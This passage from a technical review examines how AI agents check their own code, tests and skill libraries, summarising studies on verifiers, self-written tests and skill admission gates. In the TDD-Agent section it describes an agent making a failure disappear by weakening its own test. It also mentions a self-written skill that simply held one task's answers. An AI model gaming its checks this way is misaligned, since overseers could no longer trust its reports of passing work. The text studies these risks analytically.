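The researchers also found that, on most problems, each model judged a larger share of its steps correctly than it had written correctly. They take this as a hopeful sign that a verifier need not be as strong as the generator. But a model that accepted every step would get the same score on both measures, so the comparison shows only that the models caught more wrong steps than they rejected correct ones. The newer models that have replaced GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably find more of the mistakes in these solutions, but their own mistakes may be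 harder to find.

### Why checks fail together

Some errors are slips, which the model has the knowledge to avoid and would detect on a second look. Others come from gaps or errors in its knowledge, like the assumption about dates in the invoice example, and the model is likely to miss these when it checks its work.

Suppose that half of a model's errors are slips and half are misconceptions, and that its check passes 10% of the slips and 90% of the misconceptions. One check passes half of all errors. If repeated checks were independent, five in a row would pass only about 3%. They would actually pass about 30%, because almost no slips would remain but each check would still pass 90% of the remaining misconceptions.

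A second model used as a checker may share the first model's misconception. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions that each had three wrong options. If two models that were both wrong had chosen at random among those options, they would have agreed a third of the time, but real pairs agreed substantially more often. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same underlying design, and between more accurate models. An agent built on a leading model may therefore gain less than expected from using another leading model as its checker.

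*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even stronger pattern among 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. Both studies tested how models answer questions. The overlap could be smaller when models check answers, because a model might reject a wrong answer that it would have given itself.

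### More checking, or a different checker

A model can spend more computation on checking its work without needing ground truth. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) describes a strict version of this approach for choosing which of a model's solutions to train on. The model first infers the question from the solution and compares its guess with the real question. It then looks for factual, arithmetic and logical errors, and finally judges whether the solution is complete and correct. The developer can repeat each stage, and rejects any solution that fails even once.

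Requiring a candidate to pass every check removes many slips but also rejects more good solutions. Misconceptions would mostly remain. Longer reasoning, as in *Hard2Verify*, looks like a better use of the same computation, since a model can sometimes work out in a long check what it missed in a short one.

A different model can catch misconceptions that it does not share, also without ground truth, but someone has to choose that model. In the Colombian study, an agent could have beaten the majority vote by trusting the best model, but it would have needed the true answers to some questions to identify it. The cross-checking results from Song and Jain, described earlier, also suggest that a weak checker can be worse than none.

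### Combining many weak verifiers

Saad-Falcon and colleagues built Weaver, a system that combines 33 imperfect verifiers. Some are general models acting as judges, and others are reward models trained to score answers. Averaging their scores works poorly because some verifiers are much better than others, so Weaver estimates how reliable each one is and weights it accordingly.

It does this mostly from how often the verifiers agree. Let *p* be the share of answers that are correct, *t*₁ and *t*₂ the rates at which two verifiers accept correct answers, and β₁ and β₂ the rates at which they accept wrong ones. If their errors are independent once the truth is fixed, then

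P(both accept) = *p* *t*₁*t*₂ + (1 − *p*) β₁β₂

Weaver can measure how often both verifiers in a pair accept an answer, which gives one equation for each pair. It then finds the rates that best fit all these equations and how often each verifier accepts answers overall.

Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four test sets covering mathematics, science and general knowledge. Its first answer was right 68.4% of the time on average. Majority voting raised accuracy to 72.2% and Weaver raised it to 87.7%, while a self-verification method lowered it to 66.9%. A perfect selector would have reached 91.9%, so Weaver achieved 82% of the possible gain over the first answer. GPT-5.4-mini's self-checking achieved 36% in Jain's AIME experiment, though on different tasks.

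Weaver needs the true answers for about 1% of the test set, often just five to ten questions, to estimate *p*. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also tried fitting Weaver separately to questions of different difficulty, grouped by the ratio of correct to incorrect answers. Measuring that ratio directly takes far more labels. The reward models add more outside information from their own training.

Weaver's weak point is its assumption that verifiers are independent. If two verifiers share a misconception, they agree more often than the equation allows for, and Weaver may overestimate their accuracy and give both more weight. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that adding verifiers brought diminishing returns, and attribute this to shared biases on hard questions. Weaver also had trouble with a difficult mathematics competition where few of the 100 answers were correct. An agent attempting unfamiliar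 work could face both problems. Because Weaver picks the best of many answers, a developer using it as a gate would still have to decide when the best answer is good enough.

### Training a verifier against reference solutions

Wu and Raghunathan observe that a model often can't find the flaw in a plausible solution by itself, but can when it has a correct solution to compare it with. They use this to train a verifier with two copies of the same model. One copy sees a reference solution. The other, the verifier, writes feedback on an attempt without seeing the reference, and training shifts its word choices towards those the first copy would have made. The verifier is also rewarded for correct verdicts. After training, it works without reference solutions.

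The main experiments used Qwen3-8B as both generator and verifier, with up to 20 rounds of feedback and revision. On mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B had solved in fewer than 20% of attempts, its accuracy was 20.6% with the untrained verifier and 27.4% with the trained one. On problems it had never solved in 32 attempts, its accuracy reached 5.5% with the trained verifier, up to twice that with the untrained one. Rewarding the verifier only for correct verdicts helped slightly, so it also had to learn to explain what was wrong.

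The gains were larger in science. On questions that Qwen3-8B had failed on every earlier attempt, it scored 1.5% without checking, 2.1% with untrained self-checking and 21.0% with the trained verifier. The much larger Qwen3-235B scored 8.0% without checking, though it did not have 20 rounds to improve its answers. When the trained and untrained verifiers accepted the same share of answers to mathematics problems, the answers the trained verifier accepted were three to five times as likely to be correct.

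A trained verifier can also be smaller than the generator. One with 4 billion parameters brought the 8-billion-parameter generator to 26.4%, nearly as high as the full-size verifier did.

Wu and Raghunathan then trained the generator with the verifier's feedback. On the easier group of mathematics problems, its first-attempt success rate rose from 36.7% to 47.7%, without the verifier at test time. More ordinary training had brought no further gain. Across both groups, a generator that criticised itself and never saw a reference solution did almost as well on the first attempt (29.8% against 31.2%) but fell further behind after 20 rounds (39.4% against 43.3%).

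Even this version depended on ground truth, because the generator earned its reward by matching the known final answer. The method therefore still needs known answers during training, though not when checking new work. Wu and Raghunathan leave open whether the method would work for code or open-ended reasoning. An agent that writes a new kind of skill has no reference version of it, so the verifier would have to apply what it learned from problems people had already solved.

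## Tests that agents write for themselves

When a model judges code by reading it, its verdict is only more model output. Running the code adds evidence that the model did not generate. For example, the invoice function may crash on a particular string, or return 4 March for it, regardless of what the model expected.

A test uses this evidence to decide whether a program passes, by comparing the program's output with an expected one. The line of code that makes the comparison, called an assertion, raises an error if the two differ. The comparison is exact, but the expected output also needs a reliable source. Software engineers call this source an "oracle", and the difficulty of finding a reliable one is the oracle problem. When an agent writes its own tests, the oracle is usually the same model that wrote the code.

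### One misreading in both code and test

Suppose the agent tests its date function on the string 03/04/2026. It still assumes that the month comes first, so it expects 4 March, and the function passes. More tests based on the same assumption would add nothing. The agent might even test 13/04/2026, expect an error because it considers the date invalid, and count the error as another pass.

A failed test is ambiguous too. It shows that the program and the expected result disagree, but either could be wrong.

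Some tests avoid the problem by checking a property that any correct output must have. The agent could check that no invoice is dated later than the day it arrived. The function misreads 132 dates a year without raising an error. Half of them come out at least 27 days too late (10 February becomes 2 October), so this check would catch them if invoices arrive promptly. The other half come out too early and would pass.

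### Agreement between many programs and many tests

One early response to the oracle problem was to generate so many programs and tests that individual mistakes would cancel out. *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) had a model write 100 programs and up to 500 tests for each problem, and ran every program on every test. It grouped the programs that passed exactly the same tests, scored each group by multiplying its number of programs by the number of tests they passed, and chose a program from the highest-scoring group.

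On one problem, 61 programs passed the same 218 tests, for a score of 61 × 218 = 13,298. Another 30 programs mishandled a boundary case but passed 226 tests, for a score of 30 × 226 = 6,780. Ranking the groups by passed tests alone would have put the faulty programs first.

On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, CodeT raised the accuracy of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 from 47.0% to 65.8%. At least one of the 100 programs sampled for each problem was correct on 92.1% of the problems, so CodeT achieved about 42% of the possible gain. It helped less on a set of harder competition problems, where accuracy rose from 0.7% to 2.1%, although 13.9% of the problems had a correct program among 1,000 samples.

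CodeT's results depended heavily on which model wrote the tests. On MBPP, another set of basic Python problems, InCoder, a weaker model, scored 34.4% with tests it wrote itself and 50.3% with tests written by code-davinci-002.

CodeT assumes that wrong programs are wrong in different ways and so seldom agree by chance. This assumption fails when programs share a misreading, as in the invoice example. One HumanEval problem asks for an array in ascending or descending order, depending on whether the "sum( first index value, last index value)" is odd or even. The correct reading adds the first and last numbers. Four programs added up the whole array instead, and together with the tests they passed, they outscored a group of three correct programs.

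For 53 of the 164 problems, the weaker model code-cushman-001 generated a correct program that CodeT did not rank first. Chen and colleagues inspected these cases by hand and attributed about a fifth to ambiguous descriptions, untested corner cases, missing import statements and similar problems. They attributed the rest to the model's failure to understand the description.

Researchers have since applied the same idea to the tests themselves. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses agreement between generated programs and generated tests to discard bad tests when no correct program is available. *DuET* (2026) tries to predict a test's expected output more accurately by combining two methods in a weighted vote. In one, a model writes a program and a computer runs it on the test input. In the other, the model itself works through pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. The vote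 may catch a coding slip that does not recur in the pseudocode, but if the code and the pseudocode both put the month first, it will confirm the mistake.

### Repairing code after a failed test

An agent can also revise its program when a test fails. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote a program and up to six tests. If a test failed, it wrote a short note on what had gone wrong and tried again with the note in its context.

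GPT-4 scored 80.1% on both HumanEval and MBPP without this method. The method raised its accuracy to 91.0% on HumanEval but lowered it to 77.1% on MBPP. Shinn and colleagues attribute the difference to the tests GPT-4 wrote. Of the programs that passed those tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP.

False acceptance cannot be the whole explanation, however. It can make the agent miss an improvement, but it cannot lower accuracy, because a wrong program that passes its tests would have been just as wrong untested. Any real fall must come from the agent breaking correct programs after they failed a bad test. This could have happened often, since by the published rates 59% of the MBPP programs that failed GPT-4's tests were correct. Shinn and colleagues considered such false rejections the lesser problem, because the agent may notice that the test is wrong and leave its program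 alone.

They also tried removing parts of the method on 50 hard problems in Rust, another programming language. GPT-4 solved 60% without the method and 68% with the full method. When it reflected on its programs but had no tests, it solved 52%, because it could not tell when to stop and made harmful edits. When it had tests but wrote no notes, it solved 60%. Each eight-point difference is only four problems, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much each part contributes.

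*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (2023) shows how much the source of the tests matters. The model explained its code in plain language, examined the results of running it, and revised it. Accuracy rose by up to 12% on two tasks with unit tests (tests of a single function) and by 2–3% on a database-query task without them. Shinn and colleagues point out that the unit tests were ground truth, which an agent writing a new skill would not have.

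Repair also takes extra calls to the model, which a developer could use to generate fresh programs instead. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, compared the two uses for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Code Llama. Once they accounted for the extra calls, the gains from repair were often modest and sometimes absent. Repair helped substantially more when a stronger model explained the faults, and in a small study GPT-4 also did much better with explanations from people. Olausson and colleagues conclude that the limit on self-repair is probably the model's ability to give feedback on its own code.

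### What happens when the expected outputs are wrong

In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025), Chen, Tao and colleagues compared repair using a model's own tests with repair using correct ones. They object that Reflexion used the benchmark's hidden tests to check programs before repairing them, which would make self-written tests look better than they are. Huang and colleagues had found the same flaw in early work on self-correction.

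Four models each wrote a program and ten tests per problem. When a test failed, the model received the input, the expected output and the actual output, and had up to two rounds to revise its program. The table gives the results on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more hidden tests.

| Model | First attempt | After repair with correct tests | After repair with its own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
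| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 92.1% | 85.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 94.5% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8% | 81.7% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7% | 84.1% | 75.6% |

The models' tests were mostly right. About 90% of GPT-4o's expected outputs were correct, but only 59% of its sets of ten tests contained no mistakes. If the mistakes had been spread randomly, 34% of the sets would have had none, so the mistakes must cluster in certain problems. This would happen if GPT-4o misread a problem and wrote several tests based on that misreading.

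A test set that contains a mistake will normally fail a correct program. On these easy problems, GPT-4o's first program was wrong only about 12% of the time, while 41% of its test sets contained a mistake. Most of the programs that failed were therefore correct. The share would be at least 29 in 41 even if every wrong program failed and had a mistaken test set.

When a model's programs are usually wrong, a failed test is more likely to indicate a real error. On 450 newer problems from programming competitions, GPT-4o's score rose from 46.0% to 48.0% with its own tests, and to 49.1% when it was told only that its program had failed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at 55.8% when it was told only that its program had failed, but fell to 49.3% when it saw the details. The details include the expected output, and if that is wrong, it can lead the model to change correct code.

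Chen and colleagues then removed the expected outputs. The model saw the test inputs and the value of each variable as the program ran, and had to decide for itself whether anything was wrong. After two rounds, all four models scored between 0.5 and 1.6 points higher on the competition problems. The gains on basic problems were less consistent. This version keeps the facts that come from running the code and avoids the unreliable expected outputs, but it relies again on the model's own judgement.

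All four models date from 2024. Newer models should predict outputs more accurately, but they also write fewer wrong programs, so the share of false alarms will not necessarily fall. It depends on how fast the tests improve relative to the code.

*TDD-Agent* (2026) lets the agent revise its tests as well as its code. The agent writes the tests first, and after a failure it works out whether the test or the code is at fault. If everything passes, the harness prompts the agent to add more or stronger tests, but the agent can stop if it is confident in its code. The agent needs to revise tests that are wrong, but being able to do so also lets it make a failure disappear by weakening the test, which is the conflict of interest that Guo and colleagues describe.

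### Tests in real software projects

Unlike short programming problems, a software agent's work involves editing an existing project, which the agent can run at any time. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 runs by six models on SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark has 500 reported problems ("issues") from open-source Python projects, and it uses its own tests, which can also be faulty, to determine whether an agent has resolved each one.

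The models differed greatly in how often they wrote tests, with no clear relation to how many issues they resolved. Claude Opus 4.5 resolved 74.4% of the issues and created new test files for 83.6%. GPT-5.2 resolved 71.8% and created test files for 2.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking resolved 63.4% and created them for 97.6%.

The researchers changed the instructions for four of the models to see whether a model's results depended on the tests it wrote. They asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write tests, and told Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner not to.

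| Model | Instruction | Issues resolved before | Issues resolved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | No new tests | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | No new tests | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and they largely determine its cost. None of the changes in the number of resolved issues was statistically significant. GPT-5.2 gained 27 issues and lost 27 others, so its total stayed the same. But the results don't rule out real harm from giving up tests, because the 95% interval for Kimi runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2.

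Agents that wrote no test files could still run the tests a project's developers had written or try out small pieces of code, so the experiment also did not compare testing with no testing. Each model attempted each issue only once under each instruction, and some of the compared runs used different versions of the harness. The results suggest that new test files added little to the other ways these agents could run code.

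The contents of the files may explain this. Across five models, for every assertion the files contained about five statements that printed a value. The agents were largely using the files to observe what the program did, much like the debugging method without expected outputs. For each model, between 51% and 60% of the assertions required an exact value, and so needed a correct oracle. Looser checks, such as whether a number falls within a range, were much rarer.

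Observing a program's output can be enough to repair it, since the agent only has to decide what to edit next. But admitting a skill requires deciding whether it works, and if the evidence consists of printed values, the model again has to make that judgment.

### Tests built from public documentation

The expected results could instead come from outside the model. In *OpenSkill*, Yan, Song and colleagues (2026) built an agent that starts with only a task and its files, looks up what it needs, and writes both skills and tests from what it finds.

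The system first has a research agent search the web for relevant documentation and code, then uses the findings to plan one to four skills. A separate search collects facts for checking results, such as the number of rows in a public dataset, a value that can be worked out by hand, or a published example with a known answer. The system removes the benchmark's name from its searches to avoid finding the benchmark's answers.

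The agent then writes the skills and tries them on the task. A second session of the same model acts as the verifier, which can see the files that the agent produced but not the agent's reasoning or code. It writes up to 60 tests based on the task, the files and the facts from the search. If any test fails, the agent revises its skills. If the cause seems to be missing knowledge rather than a bug, the system searches again. The process stops once every test passes, or after three rounds of revision.

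This could solve the invoice problem. If the agent looked up how British companies write dates, the verifier would expect 3 April and the function would fail. But an agent that never doubts that the month comes first has no reason to look this up.

On SkillsBench, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 25.5% without skills, 23.9% with skills it wrote in one pass from its own knowledge, 43.6% with skills from OpenSkill, and 44.5% with skills written by human experts. OpenSkill raised its score by 18.1 points and GPT-5.2's by 17.1.

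These are large gains, but they don't show that the tests were reliable. OpenSkill builds new skills for each task and then evaluates them on that same task, so the agent has already researched and practised it. Creating the skills took about 39 minutes and 749,000 tokens per task, which the agent without skills did not get. The system also uses the latest version of a skill even if it still fails some tests, so the tests guide revision but don't determine whether a skill is used.

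As a more direct measure, Yan and colleagues also compared the results of the agent's tests with those of the benchmark's hidden tests. The table converts their percentages into counts for the 84 tasks.

| | Right by the hidden tests | Wrong by the hidden tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the agent's tests | 33 | 25 | 58 |
| Failed the agent's tests | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Total | 41 | 43 | 84 |

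Overall, 48.8% of the outputs were correct, compared with 56.9% of those that passed the agent's tests. The tests passed 80.5% of the correct outputs but also 58% of the incorrect ones, so passing raised the odds that an output was correct by a factor of only 1.4. The association between passing the tests and being correct is probably real (p = 0.035), but 84 cases are too few to estimate its size precisely.

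Yan and colleagues write that the tests follow the true outcomes closely enough to serve as the only check on which skills are admitted. Used that way, the tests would have admitted 58 cases to the library, including 25 (about 43%) that did not do what the tests had certified.

Twelve of the 25 wrongly accepted outputs passed 81% of the hidden tests on average, and another eleven passed about half. Often the output had the right format but the wrong numbers. Only two were wrong throughout. Of the eight wrongly rejected outputs, three failed one or two overly strict tests. For the other five, the testing software had broken down, which a developer could probably fix.

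The 8-point gap also excludes whatever the tests contributed by guiding the agent's revisions, because the 48.8% rate was measured after those revisions.

The paper also reports that, on 15 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 judged the agent's tests to cover 88.9% of the purposes of the hidden tests, such as checking that a number is accurate. But a test can have the right purpose and the wrong expected value. A test that the invoice function "returns the correct date" covers the same purpose whether it expects 4 March or 3 April. High coverage is therefore compatible with weak agreement on the results, and the oracle problem would produce that combination.

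The agent's tests were also not completely independent of ground truth. Yan and colleagues describe the learning process as free of the benchmark's answers, but they mention an exception in an appendix. When the system asks the verifier for deeper tests, it uses a single pass-or-fail result from the hidden tests. They do not report how much this helped.

They separated the effects of searching and testing only on SocialMaze, a benchmark of social reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81.6% there with no skills. Skills written with neither searches nor tests lowered this to 74.5%. Adding tests alone raised the score to 80.8%, adding searches alone raised it to 80.6%, and adding both raised it to 82.7%. On this benchmark, then, checking mostly prevented bad skills from doing harm, and the final gain over having no skills was about one point.

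Allowing more rounds of revision made the results worse. The score was 82.7% with a limit of three rounds, 79.9% with five, and 78.0% with ten, which is below the score without any skills. Yan and colleagues suggest that the skills became fitted to the agent's own tests. The loop ends when every test passes, so the extra rounds would have gone to skills that kept failing, including any correct ones that failed only because a test was wrong.

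## What gets into a skill library, and what bad entries do to it

A bad skill in a library can do harm each time the agent reuses it, and may also mislead the agent when it writes new skills. Researchers have tried different rules for admitting skills, from no check at all to repeated trials on other tasks.

### The first gates

In *Voyager* (2023), Wang, Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 play Minecraft by writing programs. GPT-4 proposed a task suited to the agent's situation, such as making a stone pickaxe, and wrote a program for it. It ran the program in the game and revised it for up to four rounds, using error messages and reports from the game. After each attempt, a second copy of GPT-4 checked the agent's state, including its inventory, to judge whether the task was complete. If it judged the task complete, the harness stored the program under a description of what the program did, and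 retrieved it later for similar tasks.

This check was fairly easy because Minecraft reports what the player is carrying. The second copy of GPT-4 only had to decide whether the agent now had a stone pickaxe, without judging the code. It still made mistakes, such as not recognising that a piece of string meant the agent had beaten a spider.

Without the check, the agent discovered 73% fewer items. That drop can't be attributed to the library alone, because the check also determined when the agent retried a task and when it moved on. Good proposals mattered just as much. Choosing tasks at random led to 93% fewer items, and writing code with GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5 led to 5.7 times as many.

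Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023) checked new tools against known answers in *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (LATM). GPT-4 received three solved examples of one type of problem, such as finding a time for a meeting, and wrote a Python function to solve problems of that type. It then turned three more solved examples into unit tests. If the function passed, a cheaper model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, could call it on new problems. The expected answers in the tests came from the examples rather than from GPT-4, which avoided the oracle problem.

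However, a function that fails on 20% of problems will still pass all three tests about half the time (0.8³ = 51%).

Completing one task also doesn't show that a skill helps with others. *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that Voyager never checked whether a new skill made the agent worse at other tasks. A test like Voyager's would have let the invoice function into the library.

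### Skills written before anyone has solved the task

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) compares skills that agents wrote for themselves with skills written by people. The latest version of the benchmark has 87 tasks in eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science, and a program checks the result of each task. The human-written skills must cover a class of problems and may not contain the answer to the task.

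For the self-written skills, one agent session read the task and wrote skills for it, with instructions not to solve the task directly. A fresh session then attempted the task with only those skills. The skills were not screened for quality before use.

| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
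| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Self-written skills lowered success by 8.1 to 11.5 points, while human-written ones raised it by 18.2 to 24.8 points. For each agent, three to eight of the 261 runs with self-written skills are missing. Counting these as failures would explain only one to three points of the drop. Claude Code also ran at a higher effort setting with self-written skills than without skills, which should have helped it.

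The benefit of human-written skills is probably smaller in ordinary use, because reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. In a less selective test described in Li's survey of skill libraries, 49 public skills for software engineering raised the average pass rate by only 1.2%. Thirty-nine brought no improvement, and three made results worse.

To find out why the self-written skills did so badly, Li and colleagues examined twelve runs, mostly on tasks with extreme differences between conditions. In ten runs with Codex or Gemini, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills. With Claude Code, writing the skills sometimes interfered with the task. In one case, the first session produced a correct 3D file but saved it only to a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task. The run ended before the second session had produced a file.

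In other runs, the agent followed a skill that the audit judged to be wrong. The skill stated as fact that the coordinates of a 3D scan were in millimetres and included a script to convert them. The agent ran the script without question and submitted a mass that was off by a factor of about a thousand. The human-written skill warned against assuming millimetres. Ten days after these runs, the benchmark's maintainers changed the checker to also accept the millimetre interpretation, so the audit's main example of a wrong skill may actually be an example of an ambiguous task.

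Of these three causes, only wrong content is plainly a failure of checking. Reading the skills for errors would not have solved the other two problems. An admission test that compared the agent's results with and without each skill could have shown which skills did not help, whatever the reason.

The audit also leaves much of the deficit unexplained. An unopened skill shouldn't make an agent perform worse than having no skill. For Codex and Gemini, the researchers generated the skills in advance, so writing them could not have interfered with the task. Wrong content in the skills the agents opened may account for some of their 11-point losses, but twelve hand-picked runs are too few to tell.

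The clearest success for a self-written skill was also misleading. On a task to fix a web page, the skill listed the exact components at fault and the page elements the checker would inspect. It worked perfectly where the human-written skill failed, but only because it contained the answers for that one page.

Even human-written skills appeared to lower success on 13 of the 87 tasks. The researchers suggest that some of these skills led the agent to use a heavy procedure where a simpler one would have worked, or to abandon a better method it already knew. But the largest drop, 7.4 points, is only four runs out of 54 (three attempts with each of 18 combinations of model and harness), so many of these losses may be due to chance.

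### Skills written after a success

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *MUSE-Autoskill* that self-written skills can beat human-written ones. Their agent, also called MUSE-Autoskill, ran on GPT-5.5 and first attempted 75 SkillsBench tasks without skills. For each task where it had a successful run, it turned that run into a skill and then attempted the task five more times with the skill.

The agent produced usable skills for 47 tasks. The table also shows its results on the other 28, as implied by the published averages.

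| Tasks | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 with a self-written skill | 74.9% | 85.2% | 81.2% |
| Other 28 | 0% | counted as 0% | 24% |
| All 75 | 47.0% | 53.4% | 59.7% |

The agent therefore wrote skills only for tasks where it already had some success. On those tasks, its skills beat the human-written ones by four points, equivalent to about two tasks out of 47. Human-written skills also helped with some tasks the agent could not solve at all, and they did better overall.

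Lin and colleagues describe evaluation with unit tests as an important part of their system, but only 8% of the skill packages contained any tests. For the rest, the system relied on trial runs and feedback from the original attempt. The result therefore provides little evidence about the value of unit tests, but it shows the value of starting from a successful run, which is a form of outside check if the environment determines success.

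Codex with GPT-5.5 appears in both studies, which allows a rough comparison. It lost 11.3 points in *SkillsBench*, where it wrote skills before solving the task. In the other study, it wrote them after a successful attempt and gained 2.7 points, from 44.8% to 47.5%. The studies also differed somewhat in their task sets and in how they supplied the skills, so the timing may not explain the whole difference.

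Testing each skill on the task it came from may also make the skills look more general than they are. A manual inspection found no answers copied into the skills, but some contained file names, paths or numerical ranges from the original run. One skill for controlling a heating system used a calibration method that had worked once. With that skill, the agent's success rate on the task fell from 80% to 20%.

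The skills from MUSE-Autoskill did help another agent, Hermes, which also used GPT-5.5. On the same 47 tasks, Hermes scored 59.0% without skills, 64.3% with human-written skills and 82.8% with MUSE-Autoskill's. However, MUSE-Autoskill's skills were based on these tasks.

### Trying a skill on other tasks

A stronger gate tests the skill on held-out tasks, as SkillOpt does. Li's survey describes several variations. EvoSkill selects candidates by their results on held-out validation tasks. SkillGen counts both the failures a skill repairs and the new ones it causes, so a skill can't pass just by fixing the case it was written for. PSN accepts changes provisionally and reverses them if success on three recent tasks drops by more than 20%. If each task is run only once, a single unlucky failure is enough to trigger a reversal.

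Li concludes that some verification usually works better than none, and considers the evidence for this stronger than for any other pattern in the survey. Removing the verifier from CoEvoSkills lowered its success rate on SkillsBench from 71.1% to 41.1%. Without the steps in which it practises and verifies its skills, the SkillWeaver agent did worse on the hardest web tasks than it did with no skill library.

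But the survey does not find that more verification is always better. Strict filters can throw out skills for rare tasks. Once a library of executable skills has a good test, its developers may gain more from removing old skills or improving retrieval than from further testing.

Simple arithmetic shows how hard it is to judge one skill from its effect on success. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of its tasks. A gate gives it three runs on each of 14 held-out tasks, with and without a new skill, and keeps the skill if the success rate does not fall. If all the runs are independent, the gate will make roughly the following decisions:

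| True effect of the skill | Chance that the gate keeps it |
|---|---|
| Raises success by 10 points | 85% |
| No effect | 54% |
| Lowers success by 10 points | 21% |

The gate therefore admits about one in five of the skills that do serious harm. More runs would reduce both kinds of error, but they cannot make up for held-out tasks that don't involve the skill. If a skill is relevant to one task in fifty, there is a 75% chance that none of the 14 held-out tasks involves it, in which case the results would provide almost no evidence of whether the skill works.

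### How one bad skill can lead to others

So far, the harm from a bad skill depends on how often the agent uses it. Shang and colleagues argue that a bad skill can also corrupt the skills the agent writes later. They describe the growth of a library with the rule

M_r = M_{r−1} ∪ G(S_r), where S_r ~ π(· | M_{r−1})

M_r is the library after round *r*, S_r is the set of skills the agent writes in that round, and G is the admission gate. The symbol ∪ means that the library keeps its old skills and adds those that pass the gate. In the second part of the rule, the process for writing new skills, π, depends on the library the agent already has. Without a gate, every new skill enters the library and can influence the next round.

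The researchers distinguish three kinds of contamination. In individual contamination, a single skill lowers success. In combinatorial contamination, skills that are harmless alone do damage together. For example, one skill might save a list of invoices as a CSV file, while another deletes all CSV files to clean up after a job. Systemic contamination is the overall result, in which success rises as the library grows and then falls.

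Inheritance changes the arithmetic of false acceptance. In the earlier example, a library stayed 16% bad however large it grew, because each proposal had the same chance of being bad. Now suppose that 20% of new skills would be bad if the library were clean, and that every percentage point of bad skills in the library adds half a point to that figure. Without a gate, the bad share *x* settles where

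x = 0.2 + 0.5x

which gives 40%. A gate that passes 90% of good skills and 30% of bad ones would bring it down to 10%. These rates are invented, but they show why a gate could matter more in a library that the agent consults when writing new skills. It removes some bad skills directly and also improves later proposals.

### Five rounds with and without a gate

Shang and colleagues tested this on Terminal-Bench 2, which has 89 difficult tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. They used 50 tasks for writing skills, 14 for the gate and 25 for a final test. The agent ran on a model called Hy3 and attempted each task three times, and a program checked whether each attempt succeeded.

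With three general skills written by hand, the agent succeeded on 46% of the 50 main tasks. The researchers then let it write skills for five rounds, once admitting every skill and once using their gate.

| Round | Success without gate | Skills without gate | Success with gate | Skills with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 35 | 52% | 5 |
| 2 | 60% | 68 | 58% | 15 |
| 3 | 62% | 105 | 62% | 25 |
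| 4 | 52% | 141 | 68% | 30 |
| 5 | 50% | 179 | 72% | 37 |

The gate begins with three checks, which the researchers call "critics". A program first checks that the skill has the required format. A replay then compares the agent's success on held-out tasks with and without the skill, and rejects the skill if the agent does worse with it. Finally, a model checks the skill for invented facts, contradictions with existing skills and unsafe advice.

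A skill that passes all three still has to work well with the other skills. The gate builds the set of skills the agent sees by repeatedly adding the candidate that appears to improve joint success the most, and stops when no remaining candidate helps. This method can miss the best combination, but trying every combination of even 15 skills would mean testing 32,768 sets.

The researchers also removed one part of the gate at a time and compared the results after five rounds.

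| Version of the gate | Success | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Full gate | 72% | 37 |
| Without format check | 70% | 37 |
| Without replay on held-out tasks | 62% | 45 |
| Without review by a model | 68% | 40 |
| Without joint selection | 64% | 58 |

The replay and joint selection mattered most, and both depend on what happens when the agent uses the skills. Review by a model mattered less, which fits the earlier evidence that outside checks are more reliable than a model's judgement. But on 50 tasks, these drops amount to between one and five tasks. That is too few to rank the parts with confidence or to confirm the researchers' claim that each part catches a largely different class of bad skills.

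The replay also uses more compute than the paper suggests. According to the paper, the first two checks need no calls to a language model, but a replay has to run the agent, which is itself a language model in a loop. The ungated agent added about 35 skills per round. Trying each of that many candidates once on 14 tasks would take 490 runs, or about 390 million tokens at roughly 0.8 million per run. The 150 runs on the main tasks would use about 120 million, so checking the skills could use about three times as many tokens as the work that produced them.

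### How strong is the evidence for contamination?

The final gap between the two libraries, 72% against 50%, is fairly convincing. A rough test that treats each of the 50 tasks as one result gives p = 0.02. The decline without a gate, from 62% to 50%, is less certain because it is a difference of only six tasks, and the same test gives p = 0.23. The 95% intervals around the individual scores are about 30 points wide.

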